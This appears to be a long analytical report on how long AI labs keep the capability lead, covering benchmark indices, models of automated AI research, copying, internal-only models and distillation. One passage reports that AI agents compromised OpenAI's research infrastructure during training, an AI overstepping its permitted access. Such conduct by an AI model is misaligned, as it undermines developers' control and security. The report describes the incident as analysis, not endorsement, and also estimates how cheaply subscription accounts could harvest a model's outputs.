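In August 2026 xAI, DeepSeek and Meta were each six or seven points behind, with scores that the leading models had passed about six months earlier. The best open-weight models (those anyone can download) have trailed by four months on average since January, according to a separate analysis by Epoch AI. xAI's position had clearly declined since the summer of 2025. In July 2026, when the company, by then part of SpaceX, passed Artificial Analysis's fixed threshold, its newest model, Grok 4.5, was almost nine points behind the leader on the ECI.

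Google was hardly better placed that August. Its best released model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was five points behind Fable 5 and level with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Two months later, Gemini 4 Argon brought Google back close to first place. Flash is Google's line of smaller models, so the August score was probably a poor measure of what the company could build. The same could be true of xAI or Meta, though neither has yet recovered similarly.

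All this rests on very few cases, and people remember xAI and DeepSeek because they did well. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, was only two and a half points behind the leader in July 2024, but Mistral Medium 3.5 was 19 points behind in April 2026. Others, such as Inflection, stopped competing at the frontier. A fair estimate of how long newcomers take to reach the frontier would have to include companies that failed to reach it.

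The record also provides little evidence about how likely an outsider is to displace the leading group. No company outside today's leading three has taken first place in the 3.7 years since GPT-4 came out. If outsiders displaced the group at a rate of 10% a year, there would be a 69% chance of seeing no displacement in that time. At 30% a year, the chance would still be 33%. Both rates are consistent with this record, although they imply very different prospects for 2035.

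The group also looks more stable in hindsight than it did at the time. Anthropic, which was not among the examples in the December 2022 forecast, was in first place fourteen months later. But no company founded since that forecast has led the ECI, which is probably the most relevant fact for anyone thinking of starting one now.

### A forecast from January 2026

In January 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* forecast which company would have the best AI systems at the end of the year. It ranked five companies in each of five categories, based mostly on their standing at the time.

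| Company | Models | Data | Computing power | Talent | Research automation | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google had the best average, but the forecaster picked Anthropic, giving more weight to talent and research automation. The forecaster reasoned that the race would depend on which company got the most out of using AI to speed up its own research. FutureSearch didn't publish the weights, but Anthropic overtakes Google if talent and research automation each count more than 1.75 times as much as the other categories. At three times as much, Google and OpenAI tie for second, which is roughly where the forecaster put them.

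The forecaster's pick of Anthropic has held up fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI share the lead in capability among public models, while Google, which ranked first in the simple average, is third. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its own index, against 57 for GPT-6 Astra and 50 for Gemini 4 Argon. The forecaster was also right that limited data and computing power wouldn't hold Anthropic back much.

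But a shared lead is only a partial success, and a random pick among the three incumbents had a one-in-three chance of landing on Anthropic. The forecast gave no probability and no test for deciding the winner, so it can't be scored properly. It also seems to have underrated OpenAI. It described GPT-5.2 Pro as strong in mathematics but otherwise trailing, yet that model scored five points higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.5, which FutureSearch had chosen as the best model overall. OpenAI then stayed in first place until June.

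Anthropic ranked first in both research automation and the quality of its researchers, so its success is equally consistent with either one deciding the race.

### What the index can miss

Many of the changes at the top were too small to be sure of. In Epoch AI's September data, Fable 5 scored 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). Their order has also changed as Epoch has added data and recalculated. Fable 5 led by one point at launch, according to the news site ProPakistani. In the July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, and by September Fable 5 led again. Whether Anthropic took first place in June therefore depends on which version of the index one uses.

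A much stricter rule would count a change only when the new model's whole interval lies above the current leader's. Under this rule, there are six changes in the September data instead of 17, and Anthropic never leads. Only two of the six are between companies. Google overtakes OpenAI in November 2025, and OpenAI retakes the lead in March 2026.

That rule is too strict, because two models can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap. Epoch AI expects that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several leads "moderately". *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method that compares models directly, which should settle more of these cases than checking whether intervals overlap. For now, the seven-week median is best read as a measure of how often someone released a slightly higher-scoring model. Leads large enough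 for a customer to notice have probably lasted longer.

Benchmark scores can also be systematically biased. Developers can tune their models for public tests, deliberately or not, and the ECI includes scores that developers report themselves. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October so that 60% of it rested on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Other changes in the mix of tests may explain some of that increase, but it is what one would expect if public tests had overstated followers' abilities. The tests also vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart report that of eight benchmarks in Epoch's latest round of reviews, one passed, three had flaws, and four lacked enough information for a verdict.

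A larger problem for judging leads is that the ranking counts a model only from its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until the following April. Google's 22 days in first place came just before that release, when OpenAI already had a version of the model that would overtake it. The reverse can also happen. Anthropic had to suspend access to Fable 5 after a US government directive, so for a while customers couldn't use the model in first place. If companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, first place on a public index will increasingly reflect what they choose to sell, and a long lead could build up without appearing in the index.

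## Would automated AI research widen the leader's advantage?

If AI systems take over AI research, the company with the best models will also have the best researchers, which could increase its lead. The capability gap would probably widen a great deal, but the number of months between the leader and its rivals might not change at all, because a rival that automates its research four months later gets the same boost four months later. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that AI does a large and growing amount of their research, and so far neither company's public models are far ahead of the other's.

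### How the loop works

AI improves when developers use more computing power or better software. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools built around a model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a loop that needs only software:

1. A company builds AI systems that can do all the work of its researchers.
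2. It runs far more copies of them than it ever had human researchers.
3. The copies find better software, which makes the next models more capable or cheaper to run.
4. Those models do more and better research on the same chips, and the loop repeats.

Such a loop could run without new chips or data centres. Software was already improving quickly before anyone automated the research. Forethought estimated that the computing power language models needed to achieve a given result halved about every six months.

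Each turn of the loop adds research labour but also uses up the easier ideas. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) compare the two effects using a number, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the AI workforce that the same chips can run. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1, holds steady if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

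In their model, the time each doubling takes depends on the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is how strongly extra labour speeds up research at any given moment. It is normally below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and share a fixed number of computers.

This example uses an illustrative p of 0.3 and Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2. Each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce, which raises the speed of research by 23%, but it also makes the next doubling 19% harder. Progress therefore gets about 3.5% faster with each doubling. Ten doublings take 8.6 times as long as the first one, compared with ten times at a steady pace. They would take 5.6 times as long if r were 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, and 59 times as long if it were 0.4, the bottom.

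So in the median case the acceleration is gentle, at least with this value of p. Most of the extra speed comes from the initial jump, when AI replaces the human researchers.

### How much progress might fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden put that initial jump at between 2 and 32 times the software progress of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They hold computing power fixed, and they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so eight times the software progress amounts to about four years of ordinary AI progress per year. They also assume that software can improve by only another 6 to 16 years' worth before it reaches a ceiling. Running the model many times with different values gave these probabilities:

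| Progress, measured at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least three years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least ten years | About 20% | About 10% |

The percentages apply only after full automation, and only if nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. Growth in computing power would make progress faster than the table shows. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. They think thirty years of progress in one year would need a new paradigm.

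Their estimate of r is no better established now than in 2025. Burtsev (2026) notes in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that the available evidence still doesn't separate how strong the feedback is from how quickly research gets harder.

People have argued more about how much overall progress would speed up if researchers worked faster. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, Redwood Research guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic thought doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then seeing, which Redwood Research interprets as researchers working about 40 times as fast. If each relationship followed a simple power law, researchers working 30 times as fast would speed up progress 4.3 times on Redwood Research's guess but only 1.9 times on Anthropic's. A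 leader with automated researchers would therefore open a large gap if Redwood Research is right and a modest one if Anthropic is.

### The same lag, a larger gap

If the leader and a follower four months behind it both progressed ten times as fast as they do today, the follower would still be four months behind, but those four months would contain as much progress as 40 months do now.

The gap between the leader and a follower takes time to widen. Suppose the leader automates its research today and immediately becomes ten times as fast, while the follower continues at the old pace until it automates its research too.

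| Months after the leader automates | Gap, in months of progress at today's pace |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 22 |
| 3 | 31 |
| 4 | 40 |

After four months the follower automates too, and the gap stops growing. It closes if the leader runs out of improvements to find. If the ceiling is ten years of progress away, the leader reaches it after 12 months and the follower after 16, at which point they are level. Any lasting advantage then depends on whether the leader has meanwhile done something the follower can't undo, such as signing up most of the customers or buying most of the chips.

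If two identical companies start at different times, the lag between them stays constant, because the follower takes as long as the leader did to get from each level of capability to the next. If that lag is four months, the largest gap in capability equals the most progress the leader ever makes in four months. The right-hand column of Davidson and Houlden's table therefore gives the follower about a 40% chance of trailing by at least three years' progress at some point, if their assumptions hold.

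Lag and gap have already moved in opposite directions. Between May 2024 and August 2026, DeepSeek's lag fell by more than half while its gap more than doubled, though the stall in frontier progress after GPT-4 makes the earlier lag look larger than it was. The frontier had begun to move faster. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the best score on its capabilities index had been rising 90% faster since April 2024. Much of the acceleration came from reasoning models, which DeepSeek soon developed too. If it had come from a method that spread less easily, DeepSeek might have fallen further behind on both measures.

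### What would change the lag itself

The lag grows if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress. Suppose the leader makes ten years' progress in 12 months and the follower, with fewer chips, is only 80% as fast at each level of capability. The follower needs 15 months, so a four-month lag grows to seven months. If knowing what worked for the leader instead makes the follower one and a half times as fast as the leader was, it needs only eight months and the lag disappears.

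Fast progress makes the lag harder to change in either direction. At today's pace, the same follower, working at 80% of the leader's speed, would need twelve and a half years to cover what took the leader ten, and its lag would grow from four months to almost three years. In the fast case, the lag grew by only three months. A quick takeoff would therefore leave the companies in roughly the same order, and roughly as many months apart, as when it began, unless one of them was much faster than another.

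A large difference in computing power could widen the leader's advantage. So could a decision by the leader to keep its best research models to itself, which would stop rivals from using them or copying from their outputs. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 whether companies would keep such models internal. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to do so, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. The most common reason given for secrecy was to avoid helping competitors, followed by the scarcity of computing power. The most common reason given for release was that companies need revenue to satisfy investors.

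This was a small group, drawn from 182 invitees, and the companies have mostly kept selling their strongest models since then. Secrecy also has a drawback for the leader, because a company that sells nothing has to persuade investors to pay for all its chips, and a follower with paying customers might be able to buy more.

The leader may also be the first to run into safety problems. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. If a rival four months behind had carried on, it would have made up about an eighth of its lag. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, the leader would lose the equivalent of 20 weeks of today's progress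 in a two-week pause.

The real loss was probably less than two weeks, because some research continued. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models further in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

### The lead in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project assumes that its fictional leader, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By August 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain has about a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, has about a tenth.

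In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026 than they would without AI, three times as fast in January 2027 and ten times as fast in June. Computing power still grows at its normal rate, so overall progress is only about five times as fast in June. In July the other American companies release models close to the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January. They are six months behind, which is within the range of their lag at the start of the scenario, but they already know they can't compete, and they press the government to slow OpenBrain down.

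DeepCent cuts its lag behind OpenBrain from about six months to two by August 2027, after receiving a stolen OpenBrain model in February, but it ends up further behind in algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's algorithms improve at 10 to 25 times the ordinary rate over those last two months, so the gap equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress. The six-month lag in 2026 equaled nine months at most. DeepCent also has fewer chips, and its AI speeds up its research 10 times, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain, so the lag is likely to grow again.

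American officials in the scenario draw up a plan to seize the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. They haven't carried it out by September 2027, but doing so would put every rival further behind for reasons unrelated to research.

*AI 2027* illustrates how much a lead of a few months could matter, but it can't show that the leader will have one. At the end of 2026, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are about level, closer than the competitors in the scenario. If progress were ten times faster than today, a one-month lag would equal ten months of progress at today's rate, but it would be short enough for one failed training run or one good idea to reverse the order.

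### Closed and open laboratories

Burtsev's model, from 2026, adds the possibility that companies speed each other up. It turns on a "reproduction number", by analogy with the number of people whom each carrier of a disease infects:

reproduction number = (gain from better AI × share of the gain that survives) / rate at which research gets harder

The surviving share accounts for AI-generated ideas that fail in testing or never make it into the next model. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If it is below 1, the improvements get smaller each cycle, though AI can still speed up progress a good deal in the meantime. Fast progress alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a company's number is above 1.

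Burtsev compares three groups of developers. In the closed group, the laboratories share little, and the leader starts with a reproduction number of 1 while its two rivals start below that. In the open group, all three laboratories are below 1 but learn a lot from one another. The third group is made up of competing international blocs, which put in more effort but pass on advances slowly and unevenly.

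| Group | Research effort | Delay before an improvement helps research | First AGI | First superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 16.5 years |
| Open group | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 12.6 years |
| Competing blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 years | 13.4 years |

The gap between the closed laboratories widens gradually, without a sudden breakaway, as the leader's stronger feedback accumulates over many cycles. The open group reaches superintelligence about four years sooner, despite less effort and a longer delay, because each laboratory's advances help the other two. If that is right, a leader that shares nothing protects its position but takes longer to reach the most valuable milestone.

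Burtsev chose the model's key values rather than measuring them. In separate runs without competitors, raising the gain from better AI from 3 to 15 cut the time between AGI and superintelligence from almost twelve years to less than six months. The gradual separation of the closed laboratories probably depends on a similar choice. The starting timescale comes from expert surveys that put AGI around 2050 without this feedback, so the dates in the table have little bearing on forecasts for 2027. Even so, a leader's feedback can be strong while its advantage stays small, if enough of what it learns reaches its rivals.

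### What the companies have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures for the public to track, including how much of AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. 杨's Chinese news article *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* explains that AI "leads" when it does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

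*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

The rise from under 1% to 26% probably overstates how suddenly things changed. If many kinds of work were just short of the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them past it within months. Anthropic's models also rated Anthropic's own work, and the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

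Estimates of how much AI speeds up research vary widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the code figure and standard economic models to infer that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some METR colleagues disagreed. The inference depends on the new code being as good and concise as the old.

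Anthropic was more cautious in its August 2026 Risk Report, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is reasonably consistent with the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that the AI Futures Project derived from METR's November study.

Better experiments are getting harder to run, because people increasingly refuse to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that some open-source developers wouldn't join a study that required them to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most.

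OpenAI's evidence supports the same conclusion as Anthropic's. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the number of experiments per researcher in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI adds that its computing power had also grown, and that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as these measures. Very little of the agents' work was high-level planning. Over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

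Epoch AI looked for similar signs in the public code of OpenAI's Codex tool. It asked AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, the share of days on which one person produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The 2% represents only two days out of 101, but the share was even lower in the following quarter, which had 422 days of data. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

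This evidence doesn't show the leader widening its lead. If only Anthropic had sped up in October 2025, a rival that started level and kept to the old pace would have been about 14 points behind on METR's index a year later. But OpenAI's public models were still about level with Anthropic's. Either OpenAI sped up by a similar amount, which its own figures make plausible, or much of Anthropic's advantage is in models it hasn't released.

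### Compute, slow experiments and diminishing returns

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the most useful account of the objections. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

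Much of the case for slower progress comes down to bottlenecks. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall speed-up when only some of the work gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that the faster tasks took, and s is how many times faster they become. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, research as a whole is about nine times as fast. If it does only half the work at that speed, research is not quite twice as fast, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't improve on two. Applied crudely to Anthropic's 26%, the law gives at most a 1.35-fold speed-up, even if the work that Claude leads took no time at all. Much of any larger gain would have to come from the work on which Claude only collaborates. The calculation treats a share of the work as though it were a share of the time, so it is only a rough check.

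Computing power is the most obvious bottleneck, because AI researchers need it to test their ideas. *AI 2027* describes 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, that speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times, mainly because they lack chips for experiments. Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Davidson and Houlden's model relies partly on a similar assumption, that extra labour can always make up for a lack of computing power to some degree. If it can't, their estimates are too high.

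If the compute objection is right, the company with the best model will find it harder to extend its lead, and the company with the most chips will be more likely to win. Going by FutureSearch's January ranking, that would favour Google over Anthropic.

Slow experiments also limit the loop, because a training run can take months and a researcher who needs its result before choosing the next experiment has to wait, however fast they think. In Burtsev's model, this delay limits how fast a small difference between two otherwise identical laboratories can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and half a year before each improvement helps research, the difference takes at least ten months to double, no matter how much effort the laboratories add. Shortening the delay to 0.3 years reduces that minimum to about six months. Developers can shorten training runs by using some of their efficiency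 gains to finish sooner instead of building a larger model, but that leaves less for improving capability.

Toner and colleagues raise the problem of slow experiments mainly for work outside AI, where even the best experts learn by trial and error. Tadepalli makes a similar point about data from outside AI research. If this is right, a company's lead in AI research would be larger than its lead in anything it could sell, and followers would have more time to respond.

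Diminishing returns are the objection most favourable to followers. In what the workshop report calls a "fizzle", AI takes over more and more of the research, but the results aren't good enough to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early. The leader reaches the plateau first, and its rivals reach it some months later. Davidson and Houlden's estimates imply about a 40% chance that progress slows after the initial jump. Even then, the jump could temporarily put the leader a year or more ahead.

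Progress may instead keep requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, as AI takes over the old kinds. Research could still go very fast, but each company would depend on its human researchers, who can leave for a competitor. Anthropic's own tests partly support this. When asked to speed up a given piece of code, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing which problems to work on, but it is improving at that too, so people's advantage may not last.

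The workshop participants doubted that new data would settle the matter in advance. People who expect fast progress can treat any bottleneck as a temporary problem with the tools, while those who expect slow progress can treat any newly automated task as one of the easy ones. Field and colleagues found a similar divide, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in what they are building.

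Toner and colleagues suggest that companies disclose the gap between the models they use for their own research and those they release. If that gap grew at one company but not at its rivals, it would be a sign that the company was pulling ahead.

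## Can rivals catch up by copying?

Copying has kept rivals within months of the leaders, but it hasn't yet put a newcomer in the lead. Rivals learn a lot from the models that leaders sell, so a leader could slow them down by keeping its best models to itself, though it would lose revenue. In November 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to withhold their best models anyway, for safety reasons.

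### The fast-follower argument

According to the fast-follower argument, a rival can catch up with a company even when that company's models help to build their own successors. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, uses GPT-7 to build GPT-8, and then puts GPT-8 on sale. A rival can rent GPT-8 and use it to build GPT-9. The rival would then have the best model in the world without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

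The rival saves a lot of money this way, but it may not save enough time. OpenAI can use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 too, and it can start before GPT-8 goes on sale. If the rival starts on the day of the release, then

rival's lag = leader's delay before release + rival's building time − leader's building time

Suppose the leader builds each generation in four months and waits three months before releasing it. A rival with fewer chips needs six months to build the next generation from the released model, so it reaches that generation five months after the leader (3 + 6 − 4). The lag between released models is only two months, because the leader also waits three months to release its next generation. The rival can overtake only if the leader stops or if the rival builds fast enough to make up for its late start.

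Copying still helps the rival a great deal. Without copying, the rival would fall two months further behind with every generation. If it always starts from the leader's latest release, it finishes each model five to seven months after the leader's equivalent, no matter how many generations pass.

### Keeping the best models inside

The leader could respond by keeping GPT-8 for its own research and selling a weaker model, or one that does a single narrow job. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes another option, in which companies sell products for business, science and mathematics instead of access to the model behind them. A rival that reads a proof found by such a model won't learn much about how to build the model.

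Anthropic already keeps at least one strong model for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2, which staff use heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and which seems to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell. The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so Model 2 isn't evidence of a large hidden lead.

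OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had dangerous hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. OpenAI later released Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies have also given selected partners early access to some models.

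By late November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debate had told Mills that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company committed to internal-only models.

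Long delays before release are not new. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. The analysis assumes that Mythos finished training in mid-February, which would make the wait until Fable 5's release 114 days. Never releasing the best model would be a much bigger change, because rivals could not rent it or train on its outputs.

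Holding back its best model would also be expensive for a developer. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August, or about $5.4 billion a month. If Anthropic lost a tenth of its sales this way (an illustrative figure), it would lose more than half a billion dollars a month while still paying for its chips. Foreign customers might also switch to suppliers in their own countries, a risk that Fortune (2026) raised when Anthropic took its top models offline in June.

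Customers and investors have already pushed against stronger safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards on Mythos and Fable after customers complained that the models refused too many requests. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

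Selling to a few trusted customers is a compromise. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, puts the price of the restricted Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $40 for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A high price recovers some of the revenue lost from having fewer buyers, and a company can check a short list of customers much more easily than millions of accounts.

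Leaders can also press for rules that hinder followers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies have called for closer scrutiny of open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a developer can't withdraw such a model or update its safeguards once people have downloaded it. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say the scrutiny could entrench the largest companies. Both sides could be right, since a rule can reduce a real danger and also protect incumbents.

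### Inventing and replicating with a tenth of the computers

Most followers would be short of computing power even if they had full access to the leaders' models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether laboratories with less computing power can compensate by using it more efficiently, whether by inventing their own techniques, replicating other people's, or using distillation.

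An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one. If the richer one starts with ten times the effective computing power and both become twice as efficient, it still has ten times as much.

Inventing its own methods is the only one of these routes that could take a poorly funded laboratory past the leaders, and scarce resources give it a reason to try. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs to store earlier text, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. A laboratory with small training runs can also take more risks on untested ideas, because it loses less money when one fails.

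Epoch AI thinks the richer laboratories probably innovate faster. AI laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, so a poorer one can test fewer ideas. Some inventions also help more in larger training runs. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about double.

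The record partly supports this. Google and OpenAI produced modern language models, the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size and training, and the first reasoning models. But the richest laboratory isn't always the most inventive, since OpenAI did some of that work with far less computing power than Google had.

Copying a result is easier than producing it first, because people change jobs, talk to each other and work backwards from what companies publish. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because a laboratory can then put all its effort into one approach. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

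A follower still has to train its own model, so even if it understood a new method on the day of release, a three-month training run would give the leader three more months to improve. In practice, followers also have to find out which details matter, and MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Leaders also copy followers by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for having a tenth of the computing power.

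### How reasoning models spread

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly so that competitors couldn't train on it. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, and several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

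DeepSeek had clearly learned how to build a reasoning model, but when its model caught up with OpenAI's depends on the test. Cloutier and colleagues combined several benchmarks into one score, on which R1 was 12.1 points behind o1. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. By then OpenAI had been selling a better model, o3, for six weeks.

Followers took even longer on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had matched o1 on these tasks. Qwen, Kimi and GLM models had roughly caught up with DeepSeek but hadn't passed it. The basic idea spread in about four months, while matching o1's performance took at least twice as long.

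Later catch-ups may have been faster. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 on tests of agentic work after 4.8 months. They conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. That trend rests on only three eras and depends on which model the delay is measured from. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, OpenAI's main model when the agentic era began, and a fall from 8.5 months to six is a reduction of only about 30%.

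Benchmarks may also make followers' models look better than they are. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the same agentic tests, but SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable for their daily work.

### Training on the leader's answers

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude by training their own models on its answers. Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the three routes, because it helps poor labs much more than rich ones.

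DeepSeek's own experiments show how much ability a smaller model can pick up. It used R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with these results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
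| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and its active parameters are those it uses for each token. The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. Someone who looked only at MATH would badly overestimate how much of R1's ability the smallest model had acquired.

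Epoch AI thinks distillation can make training several times as efficient when models are judged on a broader range of tests. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, although distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones. The mini models are plausibly several times smaller, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. These comparisons measure different things, so "several times" is a loose estimate.

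The data needed for distillation is cheap. About four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. At the list price of $40 per million output tokens, those amounts would cost $160,000 and $4 million. Subscriptions could be cheaper still. Parekh calculates that a $200 monthly plan provides roughly 60 million tokens from a top model, so fewer than 70 fully used accounts could collect four billion in a month for under $14,000. A leader therefore can't rely on prices or ordinary usage limits to prevent distillation. It has to identify the accounts, hide the reasoning that makes the answers most useful, or withhold the model.

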